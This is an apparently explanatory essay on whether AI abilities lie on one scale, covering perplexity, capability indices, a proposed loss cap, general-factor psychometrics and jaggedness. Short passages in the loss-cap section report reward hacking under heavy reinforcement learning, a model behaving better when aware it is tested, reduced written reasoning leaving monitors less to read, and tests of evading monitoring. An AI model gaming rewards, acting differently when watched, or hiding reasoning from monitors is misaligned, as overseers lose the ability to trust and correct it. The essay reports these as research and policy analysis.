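In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tested models whose weights anyone can download, measuring their perplexity on code, on web text and on a miscellaneous mixture. The three values correlated strongly across models, and his main result barely changed with the choice of mixture, though the values for individual data sets sometimes agreed less well. This suggests that the ranking of models by loss depends fairly little on which text is used, provided the text is broad. That is some evidence for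 a single scale of predictive ability, but not for a single scale of everything a model can do.

### What the loss leaves out

Developers measure the loss before post-training, so it doesn't reflect anything that reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan considers the loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thinks it leaves out much of what makes finished models capable.

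Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of about 0.279, according to 机器之心, but they score 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

Faisal reports that OpenAI's o3 has a higher loss than its GPT-4.5 (about 0.902 versus about 0.876) but a better score (149 versus 137). OpenAI trained the two models differently after pretraining, using reinforcement learning to teach o3 to reason at length before answering. Kaplan concludes that the loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capability but no upper bound, so a model with a low loss is unlikely to be weak, but one with a higher loss may still be strong.

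Loss and capability indices have also improved at different times. Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the models became far more capable. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration in Epoch's index roughly to the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning, both within this period. In 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster, but Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's index nor a similar one from METR showed a matching change in trend.

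Three METR researchers have suggested an explanation in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. They think that models differ both in how well they predict and in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning. A model could improve at one without the other, much as a person can have a good instinct for chess moves without being good at calculating variations. Both capability indexes let models write as much as they need, so a model can score higher on them while its loss stays nearly the same. Pachocki's own observation that written reasoning does not reduce perplexity fits this account.

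Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress comes from outside pretraining, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion weights. The study predicts each finished model's score on Epoch AI's index from its release date and the loss of the model it was built from. At the same loss, models score 6.9 points higher for each year later they were released. The best open-weight reasoning models as a whole improved by 13.3 points a year. The ratio of these two figures gives an estimate that 52 per cent of progress comes from outside pretraining, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent.

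The two numbers together explain 90 per cent of the variation in the scores, which is good for such a simple model. But release date is only a stand-in for everything apart from the loss that improved over time, including post-training methods. The sample is also small, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result would hold for the leading companies' closed models.

The evidence is strong that loss alone cannot rank finished AI models. It gives less support to the cluster view, because better prediction and better use of reasoning could each help with mathematics, programming and many other subjects at once. Two broad numbers would then describe a model much better than one, even if its abilities did not form separate groups by subject.

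### The proposal to limit perplexity

Pachocki also wants to use perplexity to control the pace of AI development. As Kaplan describes the proposal, AI companies could all accept the same caps, defined by loss together with other measures. Each company would promise to stay below a cap until it had made a specified amount of progress in understanding and monitoring how its AI behaves. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, links the proposal's timing to alarm about AI speeding up AI research. METR had estimated that the pace of such research at Anthropic had doubled, but thought the true figure could be anywhere from a 30 per cent increase to a tripling.

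Unlike the more familiar limits on computing power, a limit on loss would reflect improvements in algorithms, which let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. According to 机器之心, most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, the threshold that laws in California and New York use to identify the most advanced models. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning starts, which could give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested yet.

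The most direct objection is that models can improve while their loss stays the same. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. If Ivanov's estimate applied to the leading companies, a perfectly enforced limit would slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov notes that half speed may still be better than full speed, and might even be the right amount of slowing. But companies under a limit would probably move researchers and computing power into reinforcement learning, which could speed up the progress that continues under the limit. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also warns that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

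Companies could also artificially raise their models' losses. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives that letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. Kaplan has less obvious methods in mind, such as changing how the training algorithm adjusts the weights near the end of pretraining. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so raising it costs a company almost nothing. To lower its score on a capability index, however, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

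A limit could also make AI less safe. Companies might use smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase high scores when the rewards are badly designed. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's evidence is an automated test for misaligned behaviour on which lower scores are better. Among four models with similar post-training, Claude Haiku 5.5, the weakest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may have made it behave better.

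There is also a safety argument for limiting pretraining. OpenAI has found that as the loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves human or automated monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects AI monitors to improve too, and considers unrestricted reinforcement learning more dangerous.

Kaplan would keep the loss as an early warning and add three other measures: a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the results, including those for unreleased models. This combination would be harder to cheat than a limit on loss alone, but the first two measures require a model that has been through post-training, so they would come too late to stop a company from building it.

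## Why abilities correlate, in people and in AI models

A capability index is useful only if scores on different tests tend to rise and fall together, as they do in people. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others and to be better at telling musical notes apart. Psychologists call this pattern, in which every test in a set correlates positively with every other, the positive manifold.

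A correlation of 1 means that scores on one test perfectly predict scores on another, and a correlation of 0 means they don't help predict them. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50 across a wide range of human mental tests. At 0.5, one score accounts for a quarter of the variation in the other, so many people still have uneven abilities. Researchers have found the same pattern of positive correlations in many cultures and in several other species, including orangutans, dogs and deer.

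### How to extract a general factor

Suppose a group of people take five tests, and every pair of tests correlates at *r*. A researcher rescales the scores so that each test has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, which makes the total variance 5. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the five scores that varies most from person to person, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1.

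All five tests are alike in this example, so the best weights are equal, at 1/√5 each. The variance of the sum is then

(5 + 20*r*) / 5 = 1 + 4*r*

The 5 comes from the tests' own variances, and the 20*r* comes from the ten pairs of tests, each counted twice. Dividing the component's variance, 1 + 4*r*, by the total variance of 5 gives its share, (1 + 4*r*)/5.

| Correlation between tests | Share of the first principal component | Share of a common factor |
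|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 52% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 84% | 80% |

The last column comes from a related method, factor analysis, which splits each score into a part due to a factor that all the tests share and a part specific to that test, such as skill with a particular question format. A test's loading is the strength of its link to the factor. Here every loading is √*r*, and the factor accounts for a share *r* of the variance. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that principal components treat all variance as shared. This is why the first component accounts for 20 per cent of the variance even when the tests have nothing in common, and why percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

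A general factor summarises the positive correlations between tests (the "positive manifold") but does not explain them. If all the tests correlate positively, the first principal component gives every test a positive weight, whatever caused the correlations. The factor also describes differences between members of a group, not the contents of any one mind. If everyone in the group could read equally well, reading would contribute nothing to the factor, even if they all relied on reading to do the tests.

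### Three explanations of the general factor

Spearman attributed these correlations to a common cause. In his account, each person has some amount of a general ability, and every test draws partly on that ability and partly on a skill specific to that test. If one test has a loading of 0.8 on the general ability and another has 0.7, the two should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed in 1916 that the same pattern can arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated processes, each stronger in some people than in others, and a test score is the sum of the processes that the test uses. If two tests each use 50 processes chosen at random, they will share about 25. If all the processes vary equally, the correlation between the two scores is the number of shared processes divided by the number each test uses, or 25/50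 = 0.5.

More generally, if one test uses a share *p* of the processes and another uses a share *q*, they correlate at about √*p* × √*q*. This has the same form as Spearman's product of two loadings, so a table of correlations cannot distinguish the two explanations. On Thomson's account, a high loading just means that a test uses many processes.

In 2006 the Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities which start out unrelated help one another grow. For example, a child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, and reading teaches the child new words. In a simplified version with two abilities, each ends up at its own starting value plus a fraction *c* of the other's final level. If the starting values are unrelated and vary equally, the final levels correlate at 2*c*/(1 + *c*²), which is 0.47 when *c* is 0.25 and 0.8 when *c* is 0.5.

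The three explanations make different predictions about training. Suppose somebody gets much better at mental arithmetic through practice. If Spearman was right and the practice improved only that specific skill, their other scores should stay the same. Thomson's account implies that other scores would rise too, in proportion to the processes they share with arithmetic. On van der Maas's account, they would rise gradually, as better arithmetic made other things easier to learn. AI developers are well placed to run this kind of experiment because they can copy a model and train each copy on a different subject.

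### The general factor in AI models

Ilić and Gignac looked for a positive manifold among language models, treating each model as a test-taker. In March 2024 they downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Many were slight variations on one another, so they kept only 591 that were reasonably distinct. The 12 tests covered common sense, mathematics, reading, and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with correlations ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 and averaging 0.73. The general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in people.

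Differences between the tests explain part of this gap. People get tired and lose concentration, and such random variation lowers correlations. The AI tests had a median reliability of 0.97, on a scale where 1 means no random error. Ilić and Gignac think human tests probably achieve only 0.75 to 0.80. Correcting for a reliability of 0.78 would raise the average human correlation from 0.45–0.50 to about 0.58–0.64. The AI tests were also less varied than a full human test battery, since they all used text. The verbal parts of the Wechsler scales, a standard set of IQ tests, correlate with each other at 0.55 to 0.60, and the same correction would raise that to 0.71–0.77. So the general factor may be no stronger in language models than in people who take a similar range of tests.

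In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) later found an even larger factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. This factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

The NeuroCognition benchmark uses three tests that psychologists give to people. Its developers suspected that existing benchmarks were too similar to one another. One of the tests is Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out which shape completes a pattern. The others measure how well the test-taker keeps track of where hidden objects have been, and how quickly they notice that a rule has changed. Across 10 models, the overall NeuroCognition score correlated at 0.86 with the average of standard benchmarks. The picture version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09 with that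 average, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles. These figures are very uncertain because each comparison included ten models or fewer, but they suggest that a general factor from standard benchmarks can miss an ability that those benchmarks hardly test.

Correlations are also high between benchmarks from different fields. Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, then compared how the benchmarks ranked models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. If mathematics and coding were entirely separate abilities, the correlation between categories should be much lower, unless something outside the models made both improve together.

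Differences in release date may be one reason AI models' abilities correlate. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. Suppose a model's score on each of two benchmarks is the sum of a part that depends on its release date, which is the same for both benchmarks, and an unrelated part with a variance of 1. If the date part has a variance of 3 among all models released since 2019, the correlation between the benchmarks is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. Among models from a single year, the date part might have a variance of only 0.3, and the correlation would fall to 0.3/(0.3 + 1), or about 0.23.

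Model size has a similar effect, since larger models tend to do better at everything. Kearns examined 4,395 models with downloadable weights on 19 groups of questions, ranging from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm, from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. The average correlation between the groups was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size. Size explains some of the positive manifold, but much of it remains among models of equal size.

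### How Epoch AI builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index turns these correlations into a single score. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. Most models have taken only some of them, so a plain average would reward models that happened to take the easy ones. The index avoids this by estimating the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time as the capability of every model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

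expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

- *C* is the model's capability, which is its score on the index.
- *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

Two benchmarks of equal difficulty can have very different slopes. WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming, and the ARC-AGI puzzles both have a difficulty of 145.4.

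| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Increase in capability needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 points | about 13 points |

ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models with capabilities close to 145, while WeirdML can compare models across a wider range.

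Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmarks in common. If an old model was tested on benchmarks 1 and 2 and a new one on benchmarks 3 and 4, their scores cannot be compared directly. A third model tested on benchmarks 2 and 3 shows how hard those two are relative to each other, which puts all three models on one scale. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 per cent, because scores near the extremes carry little information. The calculation does not use a model's size, developer or release date.

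Expected scores depend only on the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every capability and difficulty value would leave them unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 140 therefore places a model halfway between those two, but it does not mean that the model is 8 per cent more intelligent than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

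The formula assumes that one number can summarise a model's abilities, and it would produce a number for every model even if those abilities were unrelated. Better evidence for a general dimension is how well the numbers match actual scores. In Ho and colleagues' original version, the numbers accounted for an average of 71 per cent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 per cent on those with more than 40. The index also predicted a different measure well, the length of tasks that a model can complete. It accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of that length, compared with 62 per cent for the typical single benchmark.

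Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 155 overall and 160 in mathematics does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model that scores 160 overall. The indices can show that one company's models are unusually good at mathematics, but not whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software engineering, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same pace as the general index.

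### Whether one dimension is enough

The number of factors researchers report depends partly on how they choose to describe the data. Suppose there are two mathematics tests and two language tests. Tests of the same subject correlate at 0.8, and tests of different subjects correlate at 0.4. The first principal component weights all four tests equally and accounts for 65 per cent of the variance. The second contrasts mathematics with language and accounts for 25 per cent. A researcher could describe this as a general ability plus a leaning towards one subject, or as a mathematical ability and a language ability that correlate at 0.5. Both descriptions reproduce the correlations exactly, so reporting several factors is not necessarily evidence against a general factor.

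In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) analysed 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, which they labelled with names such as long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning. The factors changed little when the team left out 30 per cent of the models. The team could also use scores on 12 tasks to reconstruct most models' results on the other tasks with little error. But they chose the number eight mainly by how much variance the factors explained, and did not test whether eight factors predicted new scores better than one.

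The method of analysis also affects whether one factor dominates. In Kearns's data, ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variance. Kearns then allowed model size to influence the factors and used an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line to relate ability to scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. Kearns attributes the dominant factor to model size, but using the S-shaped curve without adjusting for size gave almost the same result (41, 37 and 14 per cent), so the curve seems to have made most of the difference.

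A fairer way to choose between structures is to hide some scores, fit each structure to the rest, and see which predicts the hidden ones best. Adding factors never worsens the fit to the visible scores, but the extra factors may only be fitting noise. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six structures this way in *AI Cartography*, using more than 4,000 models' answers to questions from six benchmarks. The first column of results shows how well each structure separates right answers from wrong ones, on the same scale as ADeLe's predictions (0.5 is guessing).

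| Assumed structure | Separating right from wrong | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| A general ability plus an unrelated one for each benchmark | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| Only unrelated abilities, one for each benchmark | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| A general ability that works through the benchmark abilities | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Only a general ability | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| A general ability plus related benchmark abilities | 0.77 | 0.32 |
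| Only related abilities, one for each benchmark | 0.73 | 0.35 |

A general ability plus specific ones predicted the hidden answers best, but only slightly better than unrelated abilities did, probably because a model's other answers on a benchmark are already a good guide to its hidden ones. Unrelated abilities would be useless for predicting how a model will do on a benchmark it has never taken, since nothing would carry over from other benchmarks. They also matched the correlations between questions less well than any other structure. The two structures at the bottom of the table matched those correlations at least as well as the rest but predicted poorly, a sign that they had fitted noise.

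*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) also found evidence for more than one dimension, but not many more. Across 84 models and 133 benchmarks, its predictions of hidden scores were most accurate with two dimensions and got worse with three or more. Kearns used a new method and principal components to predict the best models' scores on a new group of questions. The new method had a lower average error, 1.156 against 1.473, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both methods used five dimensions, so the result does not help to choose between one and several.

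The case for several dimensions is stronger when people and models are scored on the same scale. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) notes that most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles like ARC-AGI but score near chance on the science benchmark GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single ranking can reproduce both results. The lab therefore fitted four abilities, corresponding roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. Together, these four abilities predicted left-out scores much better than a single index did.

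The lab's four abilities are less certain than its finding that one ability is too few. Only 6 per cent of its table of test-takers and benchmarks was filled in, and repeated runs produced the same four abilities only after the lab added assumptions, such as that new models in a series usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The contrast with people still matters for the single-scale view, because finding a general factor among AI models does not show that AI models and people can be ranked together on that factor.

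These results don't guarantee good predictions for future models. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* tests 11 methods for estimating a model's full benchmark score from a small sample of questions. All 11 were much less accurate for models stronger than the ones used to fit them.

### Deep and contingent worlds

Greg Burnham, in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, describes two possible reasons why a single dimension predicts AI scores so well. In what he calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it helps with everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and work on one does nothing for the others. Scores still correlate because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve each ability separately.

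Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Suppose a company's yearly models score 20, 40 and 60 in mathematics and 30, 50 and 70 in programming. The scores correlate perfectly whether one improvement each year raised both, as in the deep world, or the company paid a separate team to work on each subject, as in the contingent world. The common cause in the contingent world is the company's budget, whereas Spearman's common cause is an ability inside the mind. The company could tell the two worlds apart by no longer paying for work on mathematics while it continued to improve programming, and checking whether the mathematics scores kept rising.

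AI systems have shown both narrow and broad ability. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was far better than any person at Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict text from the web, yet soon overtook specialised programs at many language tasks.

Burnham looked for evidence in the variation that remains after removing the main dimension. In Epoch AI's data, the first principal component explained about half the variance, and the benchmarks that contributed most to it all had positive weights. Models scored high on a second, much smaller component if they were good at tasks such as operating a computer but bad at understanding video and at very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Burnham named the component "Claudiness".

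Anthropic was known for concentrating on programming and on tasks that take many steps. Its models became very good at these without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics, as one would expect if each ability needs its own investment. Burnham considers this only weak evidence for the contingent world. The component was barely larger than one would expect from random data, and the analysis filled in many missing scores with estimates from similar models. Claudiness is also compatible with a mostly deep world in which companies can add some specialised skill on top of a shared ability.

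Like Claudiness, developers' spending is evidence against the deep world. Developers buy large amounts of specialised training material for particular industries, which would make little sense if general improvements were enough. But this material might also improve performance in other fields, in which case the spending would be consistent with the deep world.

Burnham suggests testing models on something unusual that developers are unlikely to have trained them for, and checking whether the results follow the general dimension. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports some such results. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI keeps secret, although developers probably never trained them on it. They also do nearly as well at a large programming task in rarely used languages as in common ones. Some skill clearly carries over to unfamiliar material,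 but both examples are close to the puzzles and programming that developers do train for. Epoch AI still treats the cause of the correlations as an open question.

Another experiment separates what a model has already learned from how well it can learn. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) compares 61 models on 24 benchmarks. Without extra training, the models' rankings often differed from one benchmark to another. After every model received the same extra training for each benchmark, the rankings largely agreed, and a single dimension described nearly all the scores. For models that had only been pretrained, log-perplexity before the extra training also predicted their scores after it.

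Much of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore came from unequal preparation. The result partly supports the deep world, because models that learned one subject well from the extra training usually learned the others well too. But the models still needed separate training for each benchmark to show what they could do. A single dimension could describe how well models learn, but what they know at a given time still depends on what their developers chose to teach them.

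## Whether abilities separate as systems get stronger

A general factor describes a group of test-takers, so it could explain much of the variation in scores among less capable AI models but little of it among more capable ones. The single-scale view would then fit early models well and later ones badly. Psychologists have debated the same possibility in people for almost a century.

### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

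Spearman found that test scores correlated less among typically developing children than among children with special educational needs. In 1927 he proposed that abilities correlate less among people of higher general ability, and called this the "law of diminishing returns". One possible reason is that a weakness in some basic process, such as attention, holds low scorers back on every test. High scorers would not have this shared limit, so their results would depend more on particular strengths.

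Researchers often test the law by splitting people according to their score on one test, then extracting the first principal component from the other tests in each half. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes a study of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren, split by their verbal reasoning scores. On seven other tests, the first component accounted for 43.6 per cent of the variance among low scorers and 36.2 per cent among high scorers. If every pair of tests correlated equally, the correlations would be 0.34 for low scorers and 0.26 for high scorers. The high scorers' abilities were a little more separate, but both halves had a general factor.

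Reviews mostly support the law. *Spearman's law of diminishing returns* (Blum and Holling, 2017) combined 408 studies from a hundred years of research and found that the average correlation between tests falls as ability rises. *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022) covered 51 methodologically sound studies with 264,300 participants and also found that most of the evidence favours the law. *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (2025) found the effect at all ages, especially in young adults, in a sample of 4,129 Germans who took the Wechsler tests.

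The evidence from children is more mixed. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman’s law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10. The general factor was always larger in the less able half, but most of the differences were too small to rule out chance. Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, followed 17,979 American children from kindergarten through fifth grade. Of their 34 estimates, 26 supported the law, six showed no clear effect and two showed the opposite. Most of the effects were small.

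Bardach and colleagues also found that specific abilities became more important with schooling. At the start of kindergarten, a specific mathematical ability explained almost none of the variation in mathematics scores. By fifth grade it explained about 14 per cent, while the contribution of general ability had barely changed. Specific abilities can therefore grow through teaching and practice without general ability explaining much less of the variation.

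Some of the apparent support for the law may come from how people are tested. Test-takers who are ill or unmotivated do worse on every test, which puts them in the low-scoring group and raises the correlations there. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, simulated such a disturbance and reproduced the pattern the law predicts. Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues (2021), in *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, found that a test with too many easy questions can also imitate the effect, and that a standard statistical method could not clearly tell real cases from false ones. They note that only slightly more than half of the studies in Blum and Holling's meta-analysis directly confirmed the law.

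The law is probably true on average, but the effect is modest. It also describes differences among people, so it gives little guidance about AI models.

### Krakauer's study of AI models

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), David Krakauer looked for a similar change in AI. The study collects scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half the possible scores are missing, because the newest benchmarks did not exist when the early models came out and developers stopped reporting results on the oldest ones. The main results are therefore based on only four benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programs). Some analyses add GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

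Krakauer divided the models into four periods and extracted the first principal component in each.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

According to Krakauer, the general factor was strongest while every company took the same approach, training larger models on more data. It weakened once companies began to specialise, for example by training models to reason at length or write code.

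The 64 per cent comes from only four models, too few for Krakauer's significance test. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models at random, the first component still reached 64 per cent about one time in twenty, and with four models that would happen by chance more often. The data from the last period therefore can't show that a second factor has appeared, or even that a general factor remains. There is somewhat better evidence for the fall from the second period to the third, when the first component's share dropped from 92 to 77 per cent on the five-benchmark set, with seven models in each period.

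When Krakauer pooled the models from all periods, the first component explained 93 per cent of the variance on four benchmarks and 90 per cent on five. Controlling for release date lowered these shares to 81 and 77 per cent, but every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively. The second component was not significant in any analysis large enough to test.

Krakauer then removed the general factor to see which benchmarks still correlated positively. MATH and GPQA Diamond, which Krakauer calls the reasoning group, correlated at 0.59. GSM8K and HumanEval, the execution group, correlated at 0.53. MMLU belonged to neither group. Correlations between the two groups were negative, as low as −0.80 for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. Krakauer concludes that models gain some abilities at the expense of others.

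That conclusion is doubtful, because removing the first component automatically produces negative correlations. The component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so the remainders of each model's five scores must add up to about zero. A model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below that average on another. Five remainders with equal variance that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, and Krakauer's average is −0.24.

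The grouping is more informative, though it may partly reflect difficulty, since MATH and GPQA Diamond are the hardest of the five benchmarks. The grouping was also only partly stable. Between the second and third periods, the reasoning group's internal correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.13, while the execution group's fell only from 0.41 to 0.32.

### How a narrower range lowers correlations

Correlations between benchmarks can also fall when the models' abilities have not separated. Suppose scores on two benchmarks, each with a variance of 1, correlate at 0.9 across a varied group of models. Scores on benchmark A then predict 0.81 of the variance on benchmark B, and the other 0.19 is specific to B.

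Now keep only models with similar scores on A, so that the spread of those scores shrinks to 30 per cent of what it was. Variance is the square of the spread, so the part of B's variance that A predicts falls to 0.81 × 0.09, or about 0.073. The specific part is still 0.19. The new correlation is

√(0.073 / (0.073 + 0.19)) ≈ 0.53

The correlation has dropped from 0.9 to 0.53 although no model has changed, an effect statisticians call range restriction. For the same reason, height predicts success at basketball much better among all adults than among professional players.

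A simple model shows that range restriction could account for most of Krakauer's results. In this model, every score is the sum of a general part and a specific part, and the specific parts always vary by the same amount. The table shows how the correlations among four benchmarks, initially 0.90, change as the systems become more alike in general ability.

| Spread of general ability | Correlation | Share of the first component | Krakauer's share |
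|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 92% | 92% (March 2023 to March 2024) |
| 55% | 0.73 | 80% | 80% (April to September 2024) |
| 29% | 0.43 | 57% | 64% (from September 2024) |

The spreads of 55 and 29 per cent are the values that reproduce Krakauer's correlations, so the match does not prove that the range shrank this much. But there are signs that it did shrink. On Krakauer's general-factor scale of 0 to 100, the second period includes both Llama 2 70B Chat, at 0, and GPT-4, at 58. In the last period, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 both score 100. Several benchmarks were also becoming too easy, which pushes the scores of strong models together.

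Selection can have a large effect. Korneev and colleagues simulated 17,000 people who took four tests, then selected about 12,000 of them by overall ability. The average correlation between tests of different abilities fell from about 0.57 to 0.33, even though they built no law of diminishing returns into the simulation. Studies that split people at the median partly avoid this problem, because the two halves of a symmetrical distribution have the same spread.

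Researchers could distinguish range restriction from real separation by comparing models with the same overall score. If abilities are separating, recent models with equal overall scores should differ more on individual benchmarks than older ones did, whereas those differences should stay the same size if only the range has narrowed. The comparison would need dozens of models from each period, all tested on the same benchmarks and none scoring close to full marks. The 156 models that Haznitrama and colleagues analysed would be a better starting point than Krakauer's 22, if researchers divided them by date or by strength.

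### What jaggedness means

A model is jagged if it is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others that people consider similar. Models can be jagged even if their scores on different tasks are strongly correlated, because the correlations compare models with one another rather than with people. If every model were excellent at mathematics and poor at reading diagrams by human standards, and better models were better at both, a single factor could rank the models perfectly even though all of them were jagged.

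The term comes from an experiment with 758 consultants, which *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises. Consultants who used an AI model did much better on tasks the model could handle, but worse on a task of similar difficulty that it could not. The policy researcher Helen Toner gives another example in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. Leading models in 2024 could answer about half of a set of doctoral-level science questions, but struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

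Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a measure of how uneven a model's abilities are. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide the result by the standard deviation of human scores. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these values across tasks, so a model that is equally far above the human average on every task, by this measure, has an index of 0.

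| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 1.99 above the human average | 2.29 above |
| Abstract visual puzzles | 1.02 below | 0.47 above |
| Average | 0.49 above | 1.38 above |
| Jaggedness index | 1.50 | 0.91 |

The newer model is both stronger and smoother on these two tasks, though two tasks are only enough to illustrate the method. The result is also partly due to the mathematics test being too easy for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 14.25 out of 15 and so could hardly pull further ahead there, while its puzzle score could still rise. Morris and colleagues also cap each difference at a fixed value, such as 3 standard deviations. With that cap, a very uneven model that was 4 standard deviations above people at one task and 12 above at another would get an index of 0.

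### Why models are uneven

One proposed cause is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. Toner contrasts these fields with business strategy, where nobody may know for years whether a decision was good. She also contrasts them with choosing summer camps for several children, which is not intellectually demanding but has no obvious way to be scored.

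Training material matters too. Morris and colleagues suggest that more varied pretraining data might make a model's abilities more even, while post-training aimed at particular goals might make them more uneven. The "Claudiness" pattern in benchmark scores fits this, since it seems to reflect what each company chose to work on.

In *The Shape of AI*, an essay in One Useful Thing, the business professor Ethan Mollick also points to language models' lack of lasting memory. A new employee gets better at a job over months, but a language model does not permanently learn from the tasks it performs. Toner describes a colleague who manages research funds at a university. The job requires knowing which instructions are out of date, which office can grant an exception and whom to call about it. Little of this is written down, so the colleague could not simply paste it into a model's input.

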